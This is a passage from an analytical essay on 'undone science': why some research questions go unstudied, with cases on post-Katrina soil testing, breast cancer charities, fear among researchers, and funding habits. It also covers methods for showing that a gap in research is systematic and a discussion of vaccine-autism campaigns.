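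However, much of the extra sampling was around a handful of known hazards, including a former landfill on the federal clean-up list and an abandoned pesticide store. Most people living near those sites already knew about the contamination. Other poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods didn't get the extra sampling, and in the least-sampled areas residents had to assume that no evidence of a hazard meant no hazard. Frickel, Campanella and Vincent also found that the heavily tested areas were among the slowest to regain their population, so most people who returned had no information about their own block. They don't claim that the testing kept people away.

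They trace the pattern to procedures that regulators had designed for a single waste site or vacant lot, where people know roughly where to dig. In *Hurricane Katrina, contamination, and the unintended organization of ignorance* (2007), Frickel and Vincent had already called the result "organized ignorance" and blamed the habits of scientific disciplines and regulatory agencies, which pay little attention to a place's history and ecology. History matters because New Orleans had old industrial sites that the agency might not have known to look for. In *On missing New Orleans*, Frickel examines how knowledge of contaminants left by former industry may have become hidden and then lost.

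Missing standards also contributed. EPA's *Summary of Sediment Testing from September 10 — November 27, 2005* (2005) reports that the agency detected E. coli in the sediment, but that no standards existed for judging the health risk from E. coli in soil. Officials near the refineries did have a limit, but it didn't fit the residents' question.

It is less clear that unequal power caused the gap. The agency spent more in the neighbourhoods with the least power, and no company or official obviously gained from what it missed. Experts controlled the list of substances, which the agency's scientists chose after consulting a scientific advisory board and researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. City officials and community groups criticised the programme while it was running, and the agency seems to have done some of the later sampling in response to public concern. But nobody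 had data on what residents in each neighbourhood wanted to know, so the researchers had to assume, as the EPA did, that people across the flooded residential areas wanted the same thing.

A finer survey might have revealed little about the flood's effects. *Toxic and Contaminant Concerns Generated by Hurricane Katrina*, an engineering review, suggests that high concentrations of contaminants may have been no more common after the storm than before it. Even so, a parent deciding whether a child could play in the yard would still need to know what was in the soil, since lead is just as harmful if it was there before the storm. The review adds that homeowners could test their own soil, but that without public money the cost would fall disproportionately on the poor, and little or no testing would take place.

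### Deference among supporters

In the cases so far, some residents or campaigners pressed for an answer and did not get one. Sahra Gibbon, another 2010 co-author, studied people who could have pressed for one but mostly didn't want to. She did fieldwork at a well-known British breast cancer research charity between 1999 and 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006. She read its publicity, attended its events, ran five focus groups and interviewed more than 45 fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff.

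The charity's supporters had raised a lot of money, much of it for basic research in genetics. Cancer research in Britain has relied on voluntary donations since the early twentieth century, so donors could in principle have a lot of say over it. Gibbon found that very few of the women saw their involvement as a way to influence research. They spoke of "giving something back" or being useful. One had read about the charity's £1,000 fundraising challenge in a magazine during chemotherapy. She began by raising money, later offered to proofread and edit, and said the work had given her "a whole new life".

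When Gibbon asked about research priorities, the women talked about not "stepping on the toes of the scientists". One said she did not think laypeople could "make a significant contribution to what we should study". Many regarded the charity's research as a gold standard, and some worried that training more patients to have a say would lower that standard. A few did want scientific training themselves, so that researchers would find them harder to dismiss.

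Their modesty was reasonable up to a point, since someone who has never worked in a laboratory is unlikely to improve the design of a genetic study. But choosing what to study takes different knowledge from carrying it out, and a donor doesn't need a biology degree to ask how much of the money goes to environmental causes. If supporters leave both decisions to the scientists, the charity has little reason to reconsider its agenda. Research into environmental causes then remains a concern of a small group within the movement, and the scientists never have to turn it down.

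Gibbon's interviews cannot show how common this attitude is among patients, because the women who cared most about pollution may have joined other groups. In the United States, some breast cancer campaigners had joined with environmental justice movements to pursue the question of pollution. Frickel and colleagues also thought that geneticists, who were becoming interested in how genes and environment interact, might take up the question on their own. The work would then get done because scientists found it interesting, whether or not patients had asked for it.

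### Fear of becoming an example

Scientists can also avoid a topic because they have seen what happened to someone who worked on it. In 2002 and 2003, Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed researchers at prestigious American universities about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work the researchers thought too taboo or politically sensitive to do. After ten pilot interviews, they held 41 longer ones by telephone with people in fields including neuroscience, microbiology, sociology, and drug and alcohol research.

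Laws and official guidelines explained only part of what the researchers avoided. More often, the researchers described unwritten rules, which they had discovered when they or a colleague broke one. After activists or other critics had attacked somebody's work, colleagues told the story as a warning "not to go there". Kempner and her co-authors compare this with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that punishing one offender teaches everybody else where the boundary is. A campaign against one scientist can therefore deter many others the campaigners have never heard of.

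Animal researchers told the most frightening stories. They described colleagues who had received threatening letters or razor blades in envelopes, and activists who waited outside scientists' homes. One scientist avoided primates and worked only with "lower order" animals such as mice and fruit flies, to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible". Another refused to speak until the interviewer had proved where she worked, in case she was from an animal rights group.

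Less aggressive opposition could have the same effect. Besides the researchers who avoided trials of moderate drinking, several were very unwilling to study the health benefits of giving out condoms in schools or clean needles in neighbourhoods, because they expected lay groups to object. In these cases, a movement helped to create the gap, the reverse of what happened near the refineries.

Frickel and colleagues are ambivalent about this. People with no seat on a funding committee may have few other ways to influence research, and some of the work activists oppose may deserve opposition. But when a scientist privately drops an idea out of fear, the public hears no argument about whether the study was worth doing, and patients who might have wanted it never learn that anyone considered it.

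Kempner's team chose their fields to find the range of such experiences, not to measure how common they are. They also relied on researchers' own accounts, and a scientist who abandoned a project that was going badly may prefer to blame activists. Such an account would be hard to check, because a scientist who privately decides against a study leaves no rejected proposal. The interviews are still good evidence that the mechanism exists, since several people described changing their plans because of it.

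### When following the money becomes professional

Most scientists who give up a topic do so because their grant has ended or they expect it to, not because anyone has threatened them. June Jeon did fieldwork in university laboratories to find out how scientists come to accept this, and explained it using Pierre Bourdieu's idea of habitus. Habitus is the dispositions that people acquire through training and experience and act on without much conscious thought.

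*Rethinking Scientific Habitus* (Jeon, 2019) describes a large project whose grant from the US Department of Energy was up for renewal. The director replaced a small group of field ecologists with soil ecologists whose work had more to do with getting from "field to product". According to Jeon, the soil ecologists were readier to adapt to the Trump administration's priorities for environmental science, and not simply more productive. The field ecologists thought that adapting was politically and scientifically wrong. The director left them and their research out of the new proposal without consulting them, so the department did not have to reject the research.

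A researcher whom Jeon calls Joyce came to see this kind of adjustment as part of the job. She had a doctorate in horticulture and took a temporary research post on a biochemistry project in 2001, but left because it did not match her interests. She later called leaving the most regretful moment of her career. After seven years at home with her children, the only academic job she could find was another low-paid temporary post. By the time Jeon met her, she had spent more than ten years in such jobs, and she defined professionalism as being versatile enough to work on whatever had funding.

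Jeon found the same attitude in smaller decisions. An hour before a weekly laboratory meeting, one researcher was deciding whether to present new experimental data or a computer program he had written. He asked his colleagues and chose the program, because it would make a more publishable story and please the head of the laboratory. Nobody at the meeting discussed the choice. One such decision hardly matters, but a laboratory makes many in a year, and results that don't suit the next paper can easily be dropped.

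*Invisibilizing politics* (2019), Jeon's longer study, presents Joyce's attitude as more than a private way of coping. Leaders of a research organisation repeatedly justify abandoning unfinished projects, and laboratory scientists come to accept that unfunded work should remain undone. Each side makes the other's behaviour seem normal. Political and economic control of the research becomes hard to see, because the scientists who give up a topic may sincerely believe that they are following good professional conduct.

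A simpler explanation is that Joyce needed a job. Someone on a short contract can consciously choose work that attracts funding without changing what she believes about science. Jeon admits that habitus is hard to verify, because people cannot directly report dispositions they are unaware of. Selection may also explain some of the pattern. Several researchers told Jeon that they had left universities because they were tired of reframing their work to attract funding, which they thought was hypocritical or dishonest. If researchers who object keep leaving, most of those who stay will see nothing wrong with the practice, even if nobody has changed their mind.

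The outcome for the field ecologists' research is the same under either explanation. But Jeon does not name any outside group that wanted their results, so by the usual definition the research is at most a candidate for undone science.

### The mechanisms compared

The seven cases point to six mechanisms. The studies did not test remedies, so the last column of the table is an inference from how each mechanism works.

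| Mechanism | How the question stays unasked | Clearest cases | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Nobody pays for the work, or a funder changes its priorities | Alternatives to chlorine; the field ecologists | A different funder |
| Standards | The accepted test cannot detect the effect, or there is no limit to judge a result by | Air near refineries; honey bees | New tests and limits |
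| Unit of analysis | Regulators look at one chemical or one site when the question concerns a class or a city | Chlorine; New Orleans | Rules that allow a broader assessment |
| Deference | People who could press for the research leave the choice to scientists | The breast cancer charity | A role for patients in setting priorities |
| Fear | Scientists see a colleague attacked and avoid the topic | Research on animals and alcohol | Protection from harassment, and open debate about contested studies |
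| Career habits | Scientists learn to regard dropping an unfunded topic as professional | University laboratories | Longer contracts and grants |

More money would help in some of these cases but not all. The EPA paid for more than 100,000 analyses in New Orleans, and extra funding under the same procedures might only have bought more samples from the same landfill. The British charity had money, but its supporters did not want to tell scientists how to spend it. A grant for trials of moderate drinking might attract few applicants until researchers stopped expecting trouble.

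The mechanisms also reinforce each other. When a regulator sets exposure limits as long-term averages, companies buy equipment that measures averages, and the data they collect are useful mainly to scientists who study long-term exposure. A young scientist who wants to study ten-minute bursts would have to find both a funder and a way to measure them, and might well choose an easier topic. The research can go undone without anyone opposing it. Deliberate obstruction is clearest in the cases involving fear, where some activists did mean to stop particular kinds of study.

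Seven cases cannot show how common each mechanism is, especially as researchers who look for undone science are likely to choose places where they expect to find it. Finding a mechanism at work somewhere also doesn't show that it caused a particular gap.

### What happens once the research exists

Even when someone does the missing study, others may not accept it. Frickel and colleagues warn of stigma arising from rivalry within science, because results that challengers have wanted for years are likely to come from a field's weaker research networks. They take this claim from Hess's 2007 book, and their own four cases do little to test it. The scientists Kempner interviewed did suffer for their work, but mostly because of activists.

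Scientists can also lose standing less dramatically, through where they publish. Jeon cites Hess, who reported in a 2009 article that scientists who work with civil society groups tend to publish in less influential journals without peer review. Such publications count for less in an academic career, so a hiring committee comparing publication lists could pass over these scientists without any hostility toward their results. Younger colleagues who noticed would have a good reason to choose other work, and the next such study would be harder to staff.

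More often in these cases, institutions adopted part of what the challengers wanted, as happened in the chlorine dispute. Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission stopped promoting a phase-out of chlorine in the mid-1990s after bitter resistance from industry, and Joe Thornton's book revived the debate only briefly in 2000. A year later, governments signed a treaty to phase out twelve persistent pollutants. All twelve were chlorinated compounds, but the negotiators had chosen each one because of its own well-documented properties. The treaty was an important victory for activists, but it made no progress on chlorinated compounds as a class, and thousands of others that scientists had studied much less remained unregulated.

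Opponents of animal experiments also got part of what they wanted. Their campaigns helped bring about a 1985 American law that requires federally funded research institutions to have committees overseeing the use of animals. The experiments continued under new rules, and some critics may come to support research that such a committee has reviewed. Hess notes in *Undone science and social movements* that governments have given the public a greater role in technology policy through consultations, "albeit often in highly controlled ways". People can then comment on a proposal without having any say in which proposals are considered.

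Partial adoption can do a lot of good. A company that repairs a leaking valve after a bucket reading has made its neighbours safer, whatever it thinks about averages. But partial adoption can also make the rest of the question harder to raise. When Shell presented its monitoring programme to residents of Norco, one of its engineers accepted their data as legitimate and repeated that the buckets were EPA-approved. But the programme measured only averages, so anyone who still wanted to know about the short bursts had to explain to a company already monitoring the air why it should measure something else.

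## How to show that a gap in research is systematic

There are infinitely many unstudied questions, so finding one doesn't show that a gap in research is systematic. If critics of an oil company listed a hundred unstudied questions whose answers might embarrass it, the company could list a hundred others whose answers would embarrass nobody. The critics need evidence that researchers pass over the potentially embarrassing questions more often than they would if the company had no influence.

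Scientists also pass over questions because they are hard to answer, and this can leave a systematic gap that looks just like one caused by money. To show that a gap is undone science, critics therefore have to show that unequal power explains it.

Any claim that research is missing depends on an expectation of how much there should be. Rappert (2015), in *Sensing Absence*, gives the example of someone who complains that a topic is missing from the ten o'clock news. That person must already have judged how much coverage the topic deserves. In New Orleans the expectation was easy to state, because researchers could compare the EPA's soil samples with a map of the city's blocks. Most sciences have no such map, so an analyst has to propose a baseline and defend it. One example is that people living beside refineries should have had as many health studies as people living beside busy roads.

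The research may also exist under another name. Diplomats rarely describe acid attacks on individuals as chemical weapon attacks, according to a chapter that Rappert cites, so someone who searched only for "chemical weapons" could conclude that nobody had studied acid attacks. Similarly, advocates of studying ignorance complained that scholars had neglected it, but Rappert points out that Jennifer Croissant found decades of relevant work in research on risk, ideology and race.

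### Methods for studying an absence

In *Absences* (2014), Scott Frickel asked, "How does one study what is not there?" He thought that sociologists had made good progress in theorising kinds of absence but had paid too little attention to method, and he offered ten methodological considerations as a provisional foundation for empirical work. According to *Lost in space* (Kinchy and Frickel, 2015), the task is difficult because ignorance "exists in a negative sense as an absence or near-absence". Scholars' habits add to the difficulty. In a passage that Rappert quotes, Frickel wrote that scholars of science and technology studies are "more interested in beginnings and successes than endings and failures".

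Gaudet replied to Frickel in the same year and took up four of the ten considerations: measuring relations of absence, expanding causal analysis, using multiple cases, and staying modest and alert about the absences that researchers create themselves.

Gaudet recommends measuring relations with social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom. She and her colleagues had mapped the contacts of the head of a basic research laboratory and found no commercial or economic actors among them, and interviews with people in the laboratory confirmed this. She says that power did not cause the absence, though her reply doesn't explain how she ruled it out. The example is still useful because the researchers found a real absence and did not assume that somebody had imposed it.

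Gaudet draws on Émile Durkheim's argument that knowing what function something serves does not explain how it came about. A refinery company may save a great deal of money because nobody has studied its neighbours' health. That gives the company a motive, but the gap could have arisen before the company existed, or because epidemiologists were working on other topics. Frickel wanted causal arguments to cover the structural conditions behind a gap, the mechanism that produced it, and the similarities and differences between cases.

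Multiple cases help only if they vary. In her doctoral research, Gaudet explained how ignorance arises in journal peer review using absences she found in 25 of 26 cases. The remaining case may be as informative as the other 25, because an analyst can compare them with it. Finding that an industry stands to lose from research on each of ten neglected questions doesn't show that industry causes neglect, because industries may stand to lose just as much from research on ten questions that scientists have studied thoroughly.

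Frickel's warning about researchers' own blind spots applies to the study of undone science. Rappert retells the joke about a man who drops his keys down the street but looks for them under a lamp because that is where the light is. Similarly, sociologists who rely on campaigners' petitions and press releases will learn little about fields that no campaigner has noticed.

Croissant proposed comparing cases of ignorance by properties that include chronicity (how long the ignorance lasts), granularity (how fine or coarse it is), scale (how widely it extends) and intentionality (whether anyone meant it). The air near refineries and the soil of New Orleans differ on most of these. For years, people in the town of Norco lacked air readings for short bursts. People in New Orleans lacked soil readings for most blocks of the city when they had to decide whether to return. Neither case offers good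 evidence that officials intended the gap. Because the two gaps differ so much, an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

Croissant also lists a lack of symmetry in explanation among the difficulties of studying absences. An analyst can usually trace the grant, people and equipment behind a study that exists, but when a study doesn't exist, a missing grant, an unsuitable instrument and a nervous head of department may each have been enough to prevent it. McCauley (2014), in *Using Institutional Ethnography to Examine the Social Organization of Absence*, quotes Croissant's description of absence as "overdetermined by power relations". Removing only one of several sufficient causes changes nothing, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that it never mattered.

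Hilgartner (2014) asked in the subtitle of *Studying Absences of Knowledge* whether this work is a "Difficult Subfield or Basic Sensibility". If it is a sensibility, every historian or sociologist of science should have it, and nobody needs special training. Frickel partly supports that view in his work on New Orleans, where he argues that scholars can study gaps in knowledge with the same tools they use to study how people construct it. But a decade later, Poulis (2024), in *The Consequentiality of Absences in Social Settings*, still described empirical sociology as focused on things people perceive to exist, so the sensibility has not spread very far. The sensibility is probably enough for noticing a gap, but proving that power caused the gap takes comparisons and controls like those epidemiologists use, which require training.

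### Comparing funders and comparing questions

The most obvious comparison is between funders. Suppose companies in an industry pay for almost no research on a question, while a government agency with similar laboratories pays for plenty. Then the question isn't impossible to answer, and not all scientists find it dull. But the funders may have divided the work, as when companies test their own products and leave basic toxicology to the state.

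If every funder neglects the question, the comparison is harder to interpret, because it can only detect an influence that affects some funders and not others. The funders may not be avoiding the question, or they may all share the same priorities. Frickel and colleagues would expect shared priorities, since they argue that elites set the agendas of both public and private funders.

An analyst can also compare similar research questions. Rappert lists comparing similar topics as one way researchers have tried to explain why some matters never become a concern, and describes Dimitrov's study of why only some international environmental problems led to agreements between states. Dimitrov attributed the difference to how much information was available about each problem's effects, especially its effects across borders. His comparison relied on his own judgement of how serious the damage to forests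 and coral reefs was. Anyone who compares research questions similarly has to judge which ones are alike, and a mistake can create a pattern that has nothing to do with power.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a field has one dominant funder and 200 questions that scientists could study. Forty of them threaten the funder because the answers might damage its business, and the other 160 are harmless. A question is easy if existing methods can answer it and hard otherwise. Of the threatening questions, 8 are easy and 32 are hard. Of the harmless ones, 128 are easy and 32 are hard. The scientists ignore what the funder wants, and they study half of the easy questions and one in eight of the hard ones.

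| Invented example | Easy questions studied | Hard questions studied | All questions studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten the funder | 4 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Harmless to the funder | 64 of 128 | 4 of 32 | 68 of 160 (42.5%) |

In this example, scientists study 42.5% of harmless questions but only 20% of threatening ones, even though nobody avoids a question because it is threatening. The whole gap arises because four-fifths of the harmless questions are easy, compared with one-fifth of the threatening ones, and scientists study half of the easy questions but only one-eighth of the hard ones. Multiplying these two differences, (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.125), gives 0.225, or the full 22.5 percentage points.

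The solution is to compare threatening questions with other questions of the same difficulty. In the table, scientists studied 50% of the easy questions and 12.5% of the hard ones in both groups. If they had studied none of the 8 easy threatening questions, difficulty could not explain the gap. Chance would also be an unlikely explanation, because if scientists had an independent 50% chance of studying each question, they would miss all 8 only once in 256 times.

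A weaker result would be much harder to interpret. If researchers had studied 2 of the 8 easy threatening questions, the rate would be half that for easy harmless questions, but this would be only weak evidence of avoidance, because chance alone would produce 2 or fewer about one time in seven. Dividing the 40 threatening questions by difficulty leaves few to compare, and real cases often involve fewer than 40 to begin with.

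The way the 200 questions are chosen can also bias the result. Studied questions are easy to find in journals, but unstudied ones have to come from elsewhere, such as petitions, regulators' lists of data gaps, or the open problems that scientists mention at the end of articles. An analyst who takes the threatening questions from campaigners and the harmless ones from journals will find that scientists neglect the threatening ones, because campaigners petition for studies that don't exist yet. It would also help if the people who rate each question's difficulty did not know who had funded what, and if other people judged which answers would threaten the funder before anyone counted the studies.

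### When neglect makes a question hard

Comparing questions of equal difficulty assumes that funders didn't affect that difficulty, but they may have. A question is easy partly because earlier scientists built instruments, collected data and trained students to answer similar questions. If funders avoided threatening questions for thirty years, nobody did that work, and those questions are now hard even for a scientist willing to study them.

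Suppose, in the invented example, that without those thirty years of avoidance 32 of the 40 threatening questions would be easy, the same proportion as among the harmless ones. Scientists would then study 16 of the 32 easy questions and 1 of the 8 hard ones, or 17 in all, instead of the 8 they study now. Past avoidance accounts for the 9 missing studies, but an analyst who compares only questions of equal difficulty today will report no avoidance. The table is the same whether or not past avoidance is the reason so many threatening questions are hard, so it can't show whether adjusting for difficulty prevents a false finding of avoidance or hides a real one.

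The chlorine dispute may be a real example. Frickel and colleagues describe the undone science there as a set of chemicals and processes that "might now exist but for the long dominance" of research based on chlorine. A chemist who avoids this work today because it looks too difficult may be right, even if past spending on chlorine made it difficult. But the "might" is necessary, because nobody can observe a century in which companies invested in something else. Rappert says that providing evidence of the relevance of things that did not take place "is not straightforward".

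Threatening questions can also end up harder to answer without anyone having avoided them. Companies may have paid for tools that answer profitable questions, which made those questions easy and left the rest as they were. This is closer to what Woodhouse and colleagues described, a lack of anyone with both money and interest. The gap can still count as undone science if unequal power decided whose questions got the tools, even though an analyst looking for suppression won't find any.

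Some research is difficult no matter who funds it. A study of ten-year survival, for example, takes ten years. Rappert mentions the worry that medical researchers measure whether a tumour shrinks in the short term because that is easier than finding out whether patients live longer.

History and experiment can help separate the two kinds of difficulty. An analyst can check whether harmless questions of the same type were just as hard before somebody paid for the tools. Suppose brief changes in air quality were once difficult to measure everywhere, and measuring them became routine inside factories, where companies needed it, but not outside their fences. Neglect would then be a plausible cause. An analyst can also look at what happened when somebody did invest. Residents near refineries could sample short bursts of pollution once they had a cheap bucket, so at least part of that problem had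 been hard only for lack of a device. If many years of generous funding had produced no usable method, the difficulty would more probably lie in the question itself.

### Evidence about the cause

Studying a change of funder avoids some of these problems, because questions don't usually become easier to answer when a company withdraws its money. If research on threatening questions then grows, the fixed differences between them and harmless questions cannot explain the growth. A new instrument or a public scandal still could, so the analyst should check whether research on harmless questions that need the same equipment also grew over the same years. If research on both kinds triples, the company's departure probably wasn't the reason.

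The case is stronger when research on threatening questions also shrinks after a company starts funding a field. Even then, a company may leave a field because it has heard that embarrassing results are coming, in which case the research drove out the funder. Research may also take years to change after a funder leaves, since the scientists, their equipment and the journals they publish in remain. A lack of change in the first year or two is therefore weak evidence that the funder had no influence.

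Rejected proposals show that a scientist thought of the question, wanted to study it and believed it feasible, which rules out a lack of interest as the explanation. But most funders reject many good proposals, so it is useful to compare the rejection rates of threatening and harmless proposals that reviewers scored equally highly. If funders reject the threatening ones more often, quality as the reviewers judged it doesn't explain the difference. The reviewers may share the funder's assumptions and mark threatening proposals down, so it would be worth having reviewers from another field or country rescore a sample.

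A short list of rejections doesn't show that a funder is open-minded, because scientists who expect a refusal don't apply. In the laboratory that Jeon studied, the director dropped the field ecologists before the funder saw a proposal. Interviews can recover some of these decisions. When a scientist describes an idea, why they gave it up and roughly when, the account rules out the explanation that nobody had thought of the question.

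Every working scientist gives up ideas, though, and most of those ideas threaten nobody. Interviewers who ask only about sensitive topics won't hear about the other ideas scientists gave up. It would be better to ask scientists to list all the projects they had dropped in the past five years and why, before mentioning funders or controversy, and to also interview scientists in a field with no powerful opponent. An old email or a half-finished application would make an individual account much more credible.

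Standards leave the best records because somebody has to write them down. Jaime McCauley interviewed 19 people involved in volunteer groups that test streams and rivers around Cincinnati and in northern Kentucky. McCauley used institutional ethnography, a method that starts from people's everyday work and traces the documents and rules that shape it from a distance. The volunteers knew what they wanted to find out. An angler wanted to know whether the fish were safe to eat, and grandparents wondered whether to let children play in the creek near their home.

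Ohio's Credible Data Program sets the rules for how officials may use monitoring data. Data at the lowest level are for public education only. Officials may use level two data to follow trends and judge whether clean-up projects have worked, but they need level three data for regulation. Of the four monitoring programmes that McCauley compares, only the two wealthiest were certified, both at level two. Their staff estimated that renewing the certification took eighty hours a year, and both programmes had decided that level three was too difficult. The state agency had stopped offering level two and three training because of budget cuts. A recent private course that looked similar had lasted five days and cost $3,975, and the volunteers weren't sure it would count towards certification.

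This evidence rules out the explanation that nobody asked the question or took a measurement. McCauley also argues that the data were not excluded for being poor, since the uncertified groups had scientific experts overseeing their work and followed the state's procedures. One group had a laboratory that met the standards and had drafted the paperwork, but none of its members had attended the training. These accounts come from the groups themselves, and McCauley had not yet interviewed the agency's staff. The accounts also contain no sign that anybody in the agency wanted to keep volunteers out. The agency had come to rely more on volunteers because they were cheap, while it had less money to certify them.

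Kentucky has no such law, and volunteers there have a different relationship with the authorities. Comparing the two states would test the law's effect directly, but McCauley doesn't report such a comparison. If Kentucky's regulators act on volunteers' measurements more often than Ohio's do, for groups with similar methods and rivers, Ohio's law is probably part of the reason. If they ignore the measurements just as often, the law may only have put in writing what Ohio's officials would have done anyway.

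### What would count against a claim

Anyone who claims that a gap in research is undone science should state in advance what evidence would disprove the claim. One such claim is that the refinery industry's influence explains why there is so little research on whether short bursts of pollution make people ill. Each kind of evidence could show that this claim is false.

| If the industry's influence explains the gap | A finding that would count against it |
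|---|---|
| Funders with no ties to the industry should support the research more often | They support it just as rarely, although they have the money and expertise |
| Equally hard questions that threaten no industry should get more research | They get just as little, and no investment by industry made them easier or harder |
| Research should grow after the industry withdraws its funding, compared with similar topics | It does not grow, even after enough time to train new scientists |
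| Proposals should fail more often than harmless ones with the same scores | They succeed equally often, and interviews find few scientists who held back |
| Regulators should use short measurements where no rule requires long averages | Regulators without such a rule ignore them too |

No single row is decisive, because independent funders might share the industry's assumptions, and a second cause might keep research from growing after the first has gone. But if the claim failed in most of the rows, a reasonable person would give it up, or at least stop saying that the industry was responsible. A simpler way to refute the claim would be to find that the research exists under a different name.

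A company might cite some findings that would not count against the claim. A study showing that the bursts were harmless would answer the residents' question, but it wouldn't explain why they had waited so long for an answer. Evidence that no executive ever ordered anyone to stop the research wouldn't help the company much either, because the claim doesn't require an order.

Supporters of a claim can also make it fit any evidence. If proposals are rejected, they can say the funder blocks the research, and if none are submitted, they can say scientists are too frightened to apply. They can say that a question nobody studies has been suppressed, and that one somebody does study was allowed through to make the funder look fair. Each of these explanations is sometimes true, but anyone who plans to use one should say beforehand what evidence would distinguish it from the innocent alternative,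 such as interviews in which scientists describe specific applications they decided not to send.

A claim can fail in part. The comparison might show that scientists neglect the bursts, but that they neglect equally hard questions about road traffic and farm dust just as much. It might also show that nobody has found a good way to link a ten-minute exposure to an illness years later. The residents would still have no answer and would have good reason to ask for better methods, but they would have less reason to think that a different funder would have found the answer by now.

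## Who decides that an unasked question was worth asking

Suppose an analyst proved that the refinery industry's influence explains why so few scientists have studied short bursts of pollution. That wouldn't show that anyone ought to study them. An industry might also have discouraged research that nobody needs, such as a study of whether refinery lights change the colour of moths. Calling research "undone" means saying that somebody should have done it, and no comparison of funders or rejection rates can establish that.

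Every research agenda leaves something out. A county that can afford one health study might study people who live near a refinery or children who live with old lead paint. People who call the refinery study undone science are claiming that it deserved the money more than something else, or that the county should have found more money. The officials who chose the lead study may know the same facts but consider lead the greater harm. A sceptic could conclude from such disagreements over values that undone science is just research the speaker would have preferred.

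Frickel and colleagues accept part of this. They write that identifying undone science can involve claims that other research deserves less attention, because society gains less and less from it or because it might do harm. But a value judgement doesn't have to be arbitrary. Doctors make one whenever they call a condition a disease, and they can give reasons that others can examine. The dispute is about whose judgement to rely on, and why.

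### The challenger's judgement

Hess and Frickel mostly rely on challengers to decide which unasked questions were worth asking. People who live near a refinery, for example, breathe its air, so they know which questions affect their lives, and a sociologist can ask them what they want.

On a cautious reading, the sociologists report that residents consider the study worth doing, without agreeing with them. The objection doesn't apply to that reading, because nobody disputes what the residents want. But it gives a funder no reason to pay for the study. The words "potentially broad social benefit" in the 2010 definition suggest that Frickel and colleagues meant something stronger.

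If challengers decide which questions are worth asking, their disagreements matter, such as those among breast cancer campaigners over environmental causes. Challengers can also be mistaken, or keep asking for research after scientists have answered the question. The campaign over vaccines and autism is a well-documented case.

In 1998 the Lancet published a paper by Andrew Wakefield about 12 children. The parents of eight said their children had developed autism after the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms* (2026), other scientists published studies refuting a link between the vaccine and autism within a year, and larger studies supported them. A journalist later revealed that Wakefield had concealed how selectively he chose the children, and that a lawyer suing over the vaccine had funded him. The Lancet retracted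 the paper in 2010.

Some of the early demand for research was reasonable. *A Broken Trust* (2009), an article in PLoS Biology, describes how American officials asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser, to review the evidence. Its panel found no sign that MMR caused autism in the population as a whole, but could not rule out an effect in some children. It called the evidence on thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in some vaccines, "inadequate to accept or reject" a link. Parents who wanted thimerosal studied at that point had identified a real gap. In 2003 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention released a study of more than 140,000 children that found no relationship between thimerosal and autism. The agency then received threats so disturbing that it called in federal investigators.

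The demands continued. About 5,600 families filed claims with the American compensation programme for vaccine injuries. The court heard test cases in 2007 and 2008 and found every theory of causation untenable. Decoteau and Underman (2015) write in *Adjudicating non-knowledge in the Omnibus Autism Proceedings* that the families' side suggested the science of autism was still undone.

The University of Wollongong in Australia awarded Judy Wilyman a doctorate for *A critical analysis of the Australian government's rationale for its vaccination policy* (2015). Her supervisor, Brian Martin, was one of the four scholars who introduced the term "undone science" in 2002. His summary of the thesis, quoted in New Matilda's *Anti-Vaccination Cranks Versus Academic Freedom*, listed missing research on vaccination as undone science and gave as a plausible reason that the findings might be "unwelcome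 to vaccination promoters". The New Matilda article accepted that research can be biased towards the wealthy and powerful, and that some areas might be neglected. Durrheim (2016), writing with a colleague in the journal Vaccine, objected that the thesis could make parents doubt immunisation when the evidence gave them no reason to.

Whether MMR is linked to autism is not undone science by the usual definition, because scientists have studied the question. But a campaigner can always ask about a different ingredient, a smaller group of children or the whole vaccine schedule, and each new question may technically lack a study. The campaign group Children's Health Defense has asked supporters to press the National Institutes of Health for research, on a page headed *Tell NIH to Stop Ignoring Vaccines' Causal Link to Autism*. The heading already gives the answer that the research is supposed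 to look for, which suggests that the group would not accept a study that contradicted it.

A poor study can also do more harm than no study. *Vaccines, Bias, and the Perils of Non-peer-reviewed Studies* (2026) examines an analysis that appeared to show more chronic illness among vaccinated children. Among other flaws, the analysis did not follow vaccinated and unvaccinated children equally. If researchers follow vaccinated children for longer, they will record more diagnoses among them even when both groups are equally healthy.

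Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who led Children's Health Defense for 15 years, is now the US health secretary. *Whopper of the Week* (Defend Public Health, 2026), an opinion piece by a group that opposes him, says he is redirecting hundreds of millions of dollars to research on environmental risks for autism. In August, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that his closed-door research had yet to produce evidence linking vaccines to autism, but President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination anyway.

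The campaigners are no longer outside the dominant institutions, so they are no longer challengers under the 2010 definition. This has not made their question any better or worse. Studying environmental causes of autism in general is not foolish, since nobody has settled, for example, whether living beside a coke plant raises the risk. When challengers demand research, there is good reason to check whether the question is still open, but if nine studies already agree, the demand is a poor reason to fund a tenth.

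### Kitcher's ideal public

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would let an imagined public decide. He set out the idea, which he calls well-ordered science, in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), and revised it in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* and Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, describe the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

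1. A group of deliberators represents everyone whom research might affect. Each begins with their own preferences.
2. Scientists explain which lines of research are possible and what each might achieve. The deliberators also learn how the results would affect one another, and revise their preferences out of respect for the others.
3. They try to agree on which problems to address and how much weight each deserves.
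4. Impartial experts estimate the chance that research would deliver what the deliberators want.
5. A disinterested arbitrator uses these estimates and weights to draw up several possible agendas.
6. The deliberators vote for the agenda that best reflects the wishes of the community.

Science is well ordered if scientists work on the problems that this group would have chosen. In 2001 Kitcher wrote of satisfying the preferences of citizens "in the society in which it is practiced" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *well-ordered science*). By 2011 he wanted the conversation to embody "all human points of view" (quoted in Jung, Kaiser and Seide) and to include people not yet born.

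By this standard, the refinery study is undone science if the deliberators would have put it on the agenda and real funders left it off. Nobody has to organise a movement first, which helps the scattered patients with a rare disease. The deliberators would also know about the study of 140,000 children, so they would probably rather spend money on other questions about autism.

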